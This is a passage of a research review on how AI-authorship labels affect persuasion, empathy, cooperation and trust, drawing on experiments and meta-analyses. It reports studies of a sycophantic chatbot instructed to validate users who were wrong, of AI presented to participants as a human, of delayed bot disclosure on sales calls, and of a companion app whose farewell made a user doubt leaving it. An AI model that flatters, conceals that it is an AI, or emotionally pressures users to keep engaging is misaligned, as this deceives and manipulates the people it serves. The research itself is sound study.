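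The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale (p < 0.001) and interest in learning more by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Perceived accuracy fell less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, much as definitions weakened the label's effect in the headline experiments. Support for basic income was only 0.02 points lower with the label (p = 0.616). That p-value implies an interval from about −0.11 to 0.06, so the label probably didn't reduce support by much more than a tenth of a point.

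This is a precise estimate of the label's effect on support, but it may not be very informative about persuasion. Wang and colleagues did not ask about support beforehand, and everyone read an article, so the comparison can't show whether the article changed anyone's mind. If it didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to weaken. Readers also saw the label only after they had finished the article.

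### Arguments against conspiracy beliefs

A conversation gives people more time to think about who is trying to persuade them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds of chat. The researchers introduced GPT-4o either as an AI or as an "expert", and separately varied whether it wrote in a more human-like style.

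Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference (all p > 0.25). Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It favoured a model without the label and style by about 518,000 to 1. That ratio combines the evidence against all six terms left out of the model, which include interactions. If each contributed equally, the evidence against any one of them would be about 9 to 1.

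Their other results allow a rough interval for the label effect. Their estimate of the difference between conspiracy theories and other beliefs has a margin of error of 2.4 points. The margin for the label effect should be about the same, because the label divided the same people into two groups of similar size. With p above 0.25, the estimated label effect was at most 1.4 points, so the true effect is probably below 4 points. An effect of 4 points would still be half of the average reduction in belief.

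The human label was also weak, since "expert" does not explicitly mean a person. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group described their partner in terms that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the result "does not mean that source effects never matter".

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method and found a clear effect. Participants from the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine each named a conspiracy theory about the pandemic, then debated it with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. The researchers presented the model either as an AI or as a person, described as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. In both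 conditions, a second copy of the model rewrote the replies in a human-like tone.

The researchers expected the AI label to make the message more persuasive, because people might feel less threatened by a machine. Instead, confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human label (a difference of 5.88 points, d = 0.30), even though none of the supposed humans was a medical expert. Participants also felt that the supposed AI threatened their freedom and self-image more than the supposed human did. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people feared judgement less from a supposed AI, but their helper was comforting people rather than contradicting them.

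Some of this difference may come from exclusions. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those with the human label. Nobody in the AI group faced an equivalent test. Including the 87 would reduce the label effect from 5.9 points to about 4 if they had changed their minds as much as people in the AI group, and to about 1.7 if they had not changed their minds at all. The people who saw through the deception did not differ from the rest in age, education or initial belief, but they could have been more sceptical of the arguments.

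These corrections bring the two experiments' results closer together. An effect of 4 points in a group where some people disbelieved the label is close to the limit of what Boissin and colleagues' data allow. Ballot and colleagues suggest the results may also conflict because people care more about who is speaking when their own health is involved, or because people have become warier of chatbots. The evidence can't yet separate these explanations.

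The label's effect also depends on which human the AI is compared with. In *Artificial Influence?*, an experiment on false or unsupported beliefs, naming an expert as the source reduced certainty significantly more than naming a fellow survey taker, but naming ChatGPT did not. This suggests that expertise can matter more than being human, although the students and trainees in the COVID-19 experiment show that expertise can't be the only factor.

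### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Labels might also protect people from bad advice. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with sycophantic AI, meaning AI that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Participants wrote eight messages each. Above the chat they saw one of four things:

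- no banner
- a basic disclosure, "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong
- the same warning, with a statement that this harms relationships and well-being

Afterwards they rated the chatbot, whether they had been in the right, and how willing they were to repair the conflict, for example by apologising.

The basic disclosure did not detectably change any rating of the chatbot (all effects below d = 0.08). It also had little or no effect on whether people thought they were right (d = −0.05) or on their willingness to repair the conflict (d = 0.03). The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter. The confidence intervals extend to a reduction of 0.15 in feeling right and an increase of 0.14 in willingness to repair, so an important benefit is unlikely.

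However, whether people think they are talking to a human or an AI could still matter despite this result. Participants without a banner may already have known that they were using a chatbot, in which case the banner would have told them nothing new. The questions afterwards also called it "the AI chatbot". The experiment therefore tests the effect of a reminder, and many real disclosures are also reminders.

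The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's intention to use it again, by d = 0.11 to 0.18. Neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people perceive the chatbot but not how much it influences them.

The warnings' effects on perceptions and beliefs were closer in size than that conclusion suggests. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09, which was not. The intervals for feeling right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the researchers' limit, so a small benefit remains possible. The evidence against a benefit is stronger for willingness to repair the conflict, at least for the warning that mentioned harms, where the interval allows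 an improvement of only 0.09. None of the warnings is likely to change beliefs or behaviour much, and they hardly changed perceptions either.

### Effort in a shared task

People may also work differently when they think an AI has done part of a job. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to evaluate three slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink water. Everyone saw the same slogans, credited either to "AI-powered marketing software" or to a marketing professional. Participants rated how meaningful the task was before and after doing it. The researchers then invited them to suggest their own slogan and counted a genuine suggestion as a sign of voluntary effort.

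| Outcome, both countries together | Effect of the AI label | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the author's ability (1–5) | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Rated quality of the slogans (1–5) | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Change in the task's meaning (1–7) | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Suggested a slogan | −3.4 percentage points | −0.08 |

The label affected people's opinion of the author much more than their opinion of the slogans, and its effect on their own task was slightly smaller still. This is partly because the trust question asked how well marketing software or a marketing professional could write slogans, so people could answer from their general opinion of each.

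About 26% of participants suggested a slogan, so a drop of 3.4 percentage points means that about one in eight people who would have suggested one did not. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 0.7 to 6 points. The reduction was 4.4 points in the Netherlands and 0.5 in the United States, where it was not significant. The difference between the two countries was not significant either (p = 0.248), so the American result is weak evidence that Americans are unaffected.

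Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people may see less need for human ideas once a machine has supplied some. People could judge their own help less useful in this way without disliking AI. The AI label was also associated with more effort in Abel's short-story experiment. Among participants who continued to a one-minute transcription task, those who thought an AI had written the story typed about 19% more words. But participants chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed before they started typing.

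### Cooperation in economic games

In a game for money, people act on what they expect from a partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn even more by betraying a partner who cooperates. In an experiment from before LLM chatbots, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*) had people play this game repeatedly with a human or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was.

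*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which bots were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when people did not know they were bots. The bias against bots persisted even after people had seen them cooperate. Because the experiment varied the label separately from whether the partner was a bot or a human, it shows that the label itself changed people's choices, and that a label effect can be large enough to cancel a content effect. It is less clear whether people who now use chatbots every day would react the same way.

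Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no such effect in a group game. Three people played ten rounds with a bot that was labelled as either a human or an AI but ran the same program under both labels. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and could keep them or put them into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four players. Each contributed token therefore returned only 0.375 tokens to its contributor, but 1.5 to the group.

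Among 236 participants, contributions were 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label. The 90% confidence interval ran from −3.75 to 2.95, within the 5-token limit the researchers set for an equivalence test. They did not preregister the test or the limit, but 5 tokens is only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The result is less precise than it looks because the statistical model controlled for what each player and the rest of the group gave in the previous round. If the AI label makes people give less in one round, they and their partners will tend to give less in the next, and the model's estimate leaves out that later drop. The model's coefficients imply that the total effect could build up to about 1.4 to 1.7 times the direct effect. Multiplying the interval by even 1.4 takes it slightly past the limit.

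The game also made the label easy to ignore. Players saw only the group's total contribution and could not tell who had given what. Some bots gave everything and others gave nothing, but this difference had no significant effect on how much people contributed. A game that hides such a large difference in behaviour would probably hide the effect of a label too. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the label may matter again when people can see what the AI does. They cite work by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

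### Why people can distrust an author and still be persuaded

A reader who thinks little of AI writing may still find its evidence convincing, such as the $18.9 billion that college sports earned in a year. The messages in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues also quoted named people, including a climate scientist and a basketball commentator, and readers could trust those experts no matter who wrote the message. Gallegos and colleagues think this factual style makes LLM arguments less dependent on their author. They expect a larger AI penalty for personal, human-sounding appeals, which give readers less to check.

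Even when trust affects belief, a small loss of trust produces a still smaller change in belief. Suppose each point of perceived accuracy adds 0.3 points of support for a policy. The British label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points, so support would fall by about 0.05 points. That is well within the study's margin of error, and detecting it reliably would take more than 20,000 people. Readers' doubts about accuracy may have been too small to change their support measurably, so the British result doesn't show that they ignored those doubts.

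People felt just as understood, validated and cared for by the chatbot despite the warnings, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that its flattery may instead influence people through these feelings. They point to earlier research in which flattery between people affected behaviour even when its targets recognised it as insincere.

A label should reduce persuasion more when it gives people a reason to doubt the argument itself. The words "AI-generated" don't reveal whether a text is one-sided. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* examines a more specific doubt, that the chatbot is politically biased. Its strongest treatment lowered ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by d = 0.31, and the paper concludes that perceived bias reduces persuasion itself. Perceived neutrality may also explain the COVID-19 result. Participants considered the supposed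 AI less neutral than the supposed human (d = −0.52), and this difference statistically accounts for 3.9 of the 5.9 points separating the labels. But they rated neutrality after the debate, so they may have judged their partner neutral because they had come to agree with it.

Players in the prisoner's dilemma must predict what a partner will do and decide whether they owe it anything in return. The label is directly relevant to both questions, and players have no argument to weigh.

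## Choosing a partner, repeated use and evidence from the field

In everyday life, people usually know whether they are writing to a person or an AI, and they can often choose between them. Studies that preserve these conditions are more realistic than experiments with false labels, but most can't isolate the label's effect because the content changes with it. A higher rating for the AI in these studies therefore doesn't rule out a penalty for the AI label.

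### Choosing between two decks

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, offered people two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first two studies, participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a deck, read a caring reply from that source and rated it on seven-point scales. The labels were always true. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies, and five student research assistants wrote the human ones.

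The third study used good and bad events, and its human replies came from the selected writers and crisis-line volunteers in the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. In the fourth, people described six of their own experiences and chose a source for the reply to each. They later received replies to one or two of these experiences. Other online participants wrote the human replies.

| Study | People | Chose human | AI lead on empathy | AI lead on feeling heard |
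|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: imagined suffering | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 (one combined score) | – |
| 2: imagined suffering | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3: imagined good and bad events, selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4: people's own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

People preferred humans in all four studies but rated the AI replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

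The preference for humans was mild. In the second study, 69% of participants chose the human deck most of the time, 16% chose the AI deck most of the time, and 14% split their choices evenly. These figures are close to the 69%, 18% and 14% expected if every participant had a 58% chance of picking the human deck each time. So this study gives little sign of separate groups preferring humans and AI. Most participants seem to have used both decks, perhaps partly out of curiosity about what each would offer, and leaned slightly towards the human one. In the first study, however, people differed from one another by more than chance would predict.

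### Ratings from people who got what they chose

Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so the higher ratings for AI don't show that AI replies would have comforted people better in every situation. Wenger and colleagues compared each person's ratings of the two sources, so the results aren't skewed by some people giving higher marks than others, but the same person may have used the two decks for different situations.

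Suppose someone would rate human replies 5 in any situation, and AI replies 6 for physical pain and 4 for grief. If this person chooses the AI for pain and a human for grief, the AI averages 6 and the humans average 5. If the person had rated both replies in both situations, both averages would have been 5. This self-selection could produce part of the AI's lead. It would also make the paradox less puzzling, since people would be choosing the AI mainly where they expected it to do well.

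The ratings also leave out the people with the firmest preferences. In the fourth study, anyone who chose the same source all six times received only one reply and had nothing to compare it with, so the comparison covers 119 of the 140 people who returned to read their replies.

People may also choose a human for reasons the ratings don't capture, like the participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues who were willing to wait for a human reader. In later studies by Wenger and colleagues, AI replies did not consistently score above high-quality human replies on how authentic they felt or how connected participants felt to the responder.

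The AI's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. It fell from 0.83 points in the second study to 0.18 in the third, where the researchers used replies already selected for quality. The situations also changed, so better writing may not fully explain the drop. In the fourth study, the human writers were ordinary online participants, yet the AI led by only 0.26 points. Each participant wrote one reply to a real person, whereas the research assistants each wrote 40 replies to imaginary people and may therefore have put less effort into each one.

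Participants rated the AI's replies 0.23 to 0.78 points higher for effort than the human ones. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, because it is unclear what effort means for a machine. Replies rated higher for effort were also rated higher for empathy, and in the second and third studies this relationship was stronger for human replies. The relationship doesn't show that perceived effort caused the higher empathy ratings, since a reader who is moved by a reply may assume that its author worked hard on it.

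### Assigning the partner after the choice

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how people respond to a partner they did not choose. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other at random, regardless of their preference, told them truthfully which it was, and had them chat by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive as the AI.

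In an earlier survey, 76% of people chose the AI, as did 70% and 63% in these two experiments. Those who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgemental than a human (by 1.93 points on a seven-point scale) and almost as supportive. Those who chose a human expected humans to be far more supportive than the AI (by 2.24 points) and no more judgemental. So the two groups differed in what they expected of each partner, as well as in which qualities mattered to them.

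Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated the conversation higher than those who got a human, by 0.72 points for empathy, 1.09 for enjoyment, 1.15 for wanting to continue and 1.22 for satisfaction. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got the AI were also more satisfied, by 0.52 points, but the other three ratings did not differ significantly. The effect of getting the AI rather than a human differed significantly between the two groups for all four ratings.

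The paper's title is slightly too strong, because the AI did better on satisfaction even among people who had wanted a human. The two groups that had chosen a human had about 160 people each, too few to detect most differences smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, so the AI may have had a small advantage on the other ratings too.

The researchers randomly assigned the partner but not the choice, so the study doesn't establish the title's other suggestion, that choosing an AI makes its support better. People who choose an AI probably already trust it more, and might have rated it just as highly if nobody had asked for their preference. To isolate the effect of choosing, researchers would need to let a random half of participants choose and give the other half the same partners without a choice.

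Shi and colleagues checked whether the AI had been more empathetic towards people who wanted to talk to it. They had a language model score the empathy in the AI's messages and found no difference between the two groups (p = 0.98). The groups seem to have reacted differently to similar messages, although an empathy score could miss other differences, such as how well the AI's questions suited what the person had written.

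These experiments can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the content. The AI wrote about 57 words per message and the human listeners about 15, so people who preferred the AI may have liked its longer replies, the fact that it was an AI, or both. Participants also wrote 29 words per message to the AI, compared with 21 to a human. But when Kleinert and colleagues changed only the label, people wrote slightly less to a supposed AI. In the live chats, the AI's longer messages and its questions may have led people to write more.

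### What five minutes of conversation changed

At the end, participants said whether they would want to discuss their next significant emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Of those who had just talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again, and that people could gradually seek less support from each other.

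The first choices suggest a different reading. Based on the group sizes, about 68% of the people who went on to talk to the AI had chosen it beforehand, as had about 62% of those who went on to talk to a human.

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The share choosing AI rose by about 2 percentage points after people talked to the AI, but fell by about 17 after they talked to a human. The comparison is approximate because the human option was "another participant" in the first question and "a human stranger" in the second. Still, most of the gap between the two groups seems to come from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again.

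The likely reason is that strangers turned out to be less judgemental than people had feared. After the conversation, people rated human partners 1.23 points higher on being non-judgemental. They rated the AI 0.52 points higher on the same measure and 1.07 points higher on emotional support. Ratings of human partners' emotional support did not rise, and people who had chosen a human received less support than they had expected. So a brief conversation can correct a low opinion of either partner. People who always turn to an AI because they fear judgement would never learn that the fear was exaggerated.

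### A month of daily conversations

Preferences stated straight after a chat may not last, so Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, and analysed data from 981 people who completed the study. Before and after the 28 days, participants indicated whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could select both a chatbot and a human.

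| Daily topic | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Preference for AI rose when people discussed personal matters or chose their own topics, but did not change when they discussed only non-personal topics. Everyone used a chatbot they knew to be an AI, so getting used to one doesn't explain the increase on its own. Of the people who discussed personal matters, 72% still said they would choose a human.

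The groups already differed at the start. If they were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap as large as 31.6% versus 20.2% only about once in a thousand times. More than 60% of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, mainly because they skipped tasks or surveys. People who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives may have dropped out of the personal group more often, leaving people who were more open to it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers and still found a clear difference between the groups, but the people who stayed may also have been easier to win over.

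Preference for AI rose more among people who received more validation, affection and empathy from the chatbot, and among those who shared more problems and feelings with it. People who were already warming to the chatbot may have confided in it more and so received more validation. These correlations therefore can't show which behaviour changed their preference.

The study had no group that talked to a human every day. A month of daily conversations with people might have moved preferences at least as far in the other direction, given how much five minutes with a stranger changed people's choices in the experiments.

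### Why the studies disagree about what people prefer

Most participants chose a human in the studies by Wenger and colleagues, while most chose the AI in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. Shi and colleagues point out that their participants expected a live conversation, where people may worry more about a stranger's judgement than they would with a single reply. In the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants only imagined the situations, so the people who wrote the replies could not judge them.

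The fourth study is a better comparison, because a stranger did read each participant's own story. People still chose a human 58% of the time. If fear of judgement explains the difference between the papers, it must come mainly from having to talk to the stranger, rather than from the stranger knowing what happened. The number of choices may matter too, because people who make six or 20 can try both sources instead of having to pick a favourite.

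The type of human on offer probably matters even more. In the 28-day study, where "a human" could mean a friend or a therapist, 82% of participants initially included a human among their choices for personal issues and only 25% included a chatbot. The experiments offered an anonymous stranger, so a preference for AI in them is weak evidence that people would choose it over someone they know.

In some settings, people have practical reasons to choose an AI. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. About 80% of those given a choice took the AI, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* They knew it was an AI when they chose it, and the agent also said so at the start of each call, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed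 Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

The researchers suggest that applicants valued the AI interviewer's constant availability, standard format and apparent fairness. None of these requires liking the AI or feeling close to it. Applicants may also have picked the interviewer they expected to make them look better, a form of self-selection described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. The groups without a choice avoid this problem, and in those groups, applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group, so the offer rate measures how well the interviews went, not how much applicants trusted the interviewer.

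### Disclosure on sales calls

An older field experiment did isolate the effect of disclosure by having the same kind of bot make sales calls with and without it. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a highly structured call from a bot or a human worker. Customers called by a bot were told so before the conversation, after it, after deciding to buy, or never.

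Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself as a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by 79.7%.

This fall in purchases is far larger than the effects of labels on ratings and beliefs, and the setting helps explain why. Participants in the experiment on policy arguments had agreed to read a message and had nothing to lose by finding it convincing. The customers had not asked for the call, and they could end it quickly and keep their money. When told they were talking to a bot, they spoke more curtly, had much shorter calls and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Purchases still fell after the researchers accounted for people who hung up.

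Luo and colleagues found that sales dropped by nearly 80% when customers were told about the bot before the conversation, and that the drop was smaller when they were told late. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) gives the 80% figure for disclosure at any point before customers buy, which doesn't match the finding on late disclosure. Customers who were told late had already heard the offer, so they could judge it by more than the caller's identity. Delaying disclosure would protect sales, but customers would go through the conversation without knowing what they were talking to.

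The experiment predates LLMs, and people who had used AI before reacted less strongly, so disclosure might reduce sales less now. A later field experiment, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect among 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from a platform's voice bot. Disclosure at the start reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words, which made the bot sound more human, improved the response even when it disclosed that it was a bot. The earlier experiment measured purchases rather than responses. The drivers also had more reason to listen, because the call could bring them work.

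### Readers who supply the label themselves

Many texts carry no label, and readers form their own suspicions. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The study counted 38 reviews (4.4%) as voicing suspicion, although two of them did not mention AI authorship.

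Reviewers most often suspected AI authorship in books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 critical reviews raised the suspicion, all about three titles. In the other seven categories, the rate ranged from 0.8% for American history to 5.7% for gardening. Some gardening reviewers gave concrete reasons, such as pictures of the wrong plants or an author who did not seem to exist, while others offered no evidence. Across all categories, seven of the 36 genuine accusations gave no reason for the claim.

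Reviews that voiced suspicion of AI authorship complained more about shallow content (d = 0.90) and poor presentation (d = 0.78) than other critical reviews did. This could be an AI penalty, or readers who disliked a book may have concluded that a machine must have written it. Two accusations show that the second can happen, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. These readers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean that the prose was generic.

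Suspicion of AI writing had no detectable effect on sales. Books with at least one review expressing suspicion had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the others (p = 0.60). However, every book in the sample was a bestseller. A book that lost most of its buyers because of such reviews would have dropped off the list and out of the study, so these ranks can't rule out lost sales. The book that drew the most suspicion had a rating of 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, even though half of its 18 critical reviews in the sample expressed suspicion. Satisfied buyers may not have noticed any AI writing, or may not have minded it.

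### Attachment to a partner known to be an AI

Users of companion apps such as Replika, which offer a persistent character as a friend or lover, have the most experience with a partner they know is an AI. Many become attached despite knowing this. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, quotes one user who wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." About a quarter of the community's discussions were about falling in love, forming an attachment or marrying.

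*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which Replika users rated themselves closer to their AI companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users rated themselves less close to their assistant than to any of the people in their lives. Both groups were rating an AI, so the label alone doesn't determine how close people feel. The products differ in design, and people looking for a relationship are more likely to choose Replika, but the surveys can't show how much each factor contributes to the difference in closeness.

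People reported closeness after a 15-minute task with a supposed AI, and interviews suggest what repeated contact adds. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one participant says the companion brought up small details from days before, which made her feel that it cared about her. Another decided to delete the app after her exams, but the companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". Young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) valued a partner who was always available, would not think badly of them and never made them feel like a burden. An experiment in which people read one reply can't capture most of these qualities.

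Knowing that the partner is an AI can also hurt users. Many participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* felt ashamed because they believed others look down on such relationships. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), which covers heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT, all the Replika users reported mental health benefits, but about a third of users across both products reported negative consequences such as shame. This shame comes from the label, but ratings of the partner would not measure it, because users can be embarrassed about a relationship and still rate the partner highly.

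These accounts show that people can form strong attachments without being deceived. The label could still have an effect, because nobody knows how attached the same users would have been to a partner they believed was human. The samples also consist largely of people who found a companion good enough to keep using. People put off by the idea of an artificial partner probably left early or never signed up, so the samples miss that part of the label's effect.

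Some researchers think that knowing a chatbot is an AI can even strengthen people's attachment to it. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media and technology researcher at Michigan State University, says in UWM's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that people are more likely to confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, and that confiding makes them feel closer to it. On this view, laws that require chatbots to keep reminding users they are talking to an AI could increase dependence. MSUToday (2026) adds that the reminders may sadden people who take comfort from a companion chatbot and already regret that it isn't human.

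The evidence for this argument is indirect. An AI label reduces fear of judgement, but results are mixed on whether it makes people disclose more, and none of the experiments followed companion users with and without reminders. The banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested hardly changed how people rated the chatbot, but participants used the chatbot only once, so the result is weak evidence of how the same reminder would affect someone who sees it every night while talking to a companion they love.

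## What the pooled studies show

Most meta-analyses of how people respond to humans and AI find a small average penalty for AI. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments by converting them to a common unit, usually Cohen's d, and averaging them, with more weight given to the more precise results. Researchers can also check whether the effect differs between kinds of study. Pooling reduces the influence of chance, but it doesn't remove flaws that the studies share, and an average of very different comparisons can be hard to interpret.

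### Two decades of consumer experiments

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to humans (d = −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14).

That interval is for the average effect across all the studies. The prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new study of the same kind would probably fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. It is much wider because true effects vary between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in a particular setting. More studies would make the average more precise but would not reduce this variation. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a third of new studies would have a true effect in favour of AI, and more than a quarter would have one of at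 least 0.5 in favour of humans.

More than half of this variation is between effects from the same article, so differences between research teams can't be the main cause. The same researchers got different results when they changed the question or the situation. Some of these differences were probably intended, because researchers often test an explanation for the penalty by looking for conditions in which it disappears.

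The average is also a poor estimate of how people respond to a message from a chatbot. Nearly half of the effects concern "algorithms", and the largest group by subject is operations and management, so many participants were judging a tool that makes decisions or recommendations, without any conversation. Only 49 of the 440 effects involve an AI with human-like features. The studies were published between 2002 and 2023, so most predate ChatGPT or appeared soon after its release.

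Doubts about performance explain only part of the penalty. It averaged −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, and was still −0.23 when the two performed equally well.

### Feelings, judgements and behaviour

Zehnle and colleagues divided the outcomes into feelings (affective responses), judgements of things like competence (cognitive responses) and behaviour. The table shows the average effect for each, by publication period.

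| Outcome | All years | Before 2010 | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | −0.31 | −0.09 | −0.72 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behaviour | −0.22 | −0.71 | – | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| Judgements | −0.11 | −0.51 | −0.40 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| All outcomes | −0.21 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.12 |

Over the whole period, the penalty was significantly larger for feelings than for judgements (p = 0.002). Similarly, in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the AI label lowered people's sense of connection more than their ratings of accuracy. The difference between feelings and behaviour could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

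The "behaviour" category includes many stated intentions. It has 131 effects, but only 67 of all 440 effects came from measuring what people actually did. Those 67 averaged −0.14, compared with −0.23 for the rest, and this difference was not significant either. The pooled data therefore can't show whether people who say they would avoid an AI really do.

The results also depend on which humans the AI is compared with. AI did worse than human experts (−0.27) but about as well as non-experts (0.01), and the difference was significant (p = 0.012). This supports the suspicion that people prefer a human doctor to an AI partly because of the doctor's expertise. An ordinary person's name may still affect responses, since the non-expert average has a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.19, and Rubin and colleagues and Yin and colleagues found larger label effects when the supposed authors were ordinary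 participants. Those experiments asked whether people felt heard or found a reply empathic, while most of the pooled effects concern objective tasks.

Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI is "often an artifact" of research methods and that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. The results for individual study features give this conclusion little support. The penalty for AI was somewhat smaller when participants had real incentives (−0.16 against −0.22) or researchers measured actual behaviour, but slightly larger in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21) and when participants saw more than plain text (−0.26 against −0.20). None of these four differences was significant, so any overall trend must come from combining several features.

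The average effect was stronger when each participant judged both an AI and a human (−0.38) than when each judged only one (−0.19; p = 0.040). Seeing both probably draws attention to the difference between them. In everyday life, people usually read one message from one author, so −0.19 may be the better guide.

### AI labels on news

Research on automated news began before LLMs, with software that turned sports results or company earnings into short articles. *Automated Journalism* (Graefe and Bohlken, 2020) pooled 12 studies with 4,473 participants and analysed the effects of the label and the text separately. Readers rated articles higher for credibility, quality and readability when told that a human had written them. Some of the averages are too large to be believable, such as an advantage of 5.1 standard deviations in readability for human-written news, so the direction of these results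 is more useful than their size.

Two later meta-analyses also found a penalty. Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, reviewed 30 experiments and found that attributing news to a machine slightly reduced its credibility. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) pooled 41 effects from 31 studies and found that labelling news as AI rather than human slightly reduced the credibility of both the message and its source.

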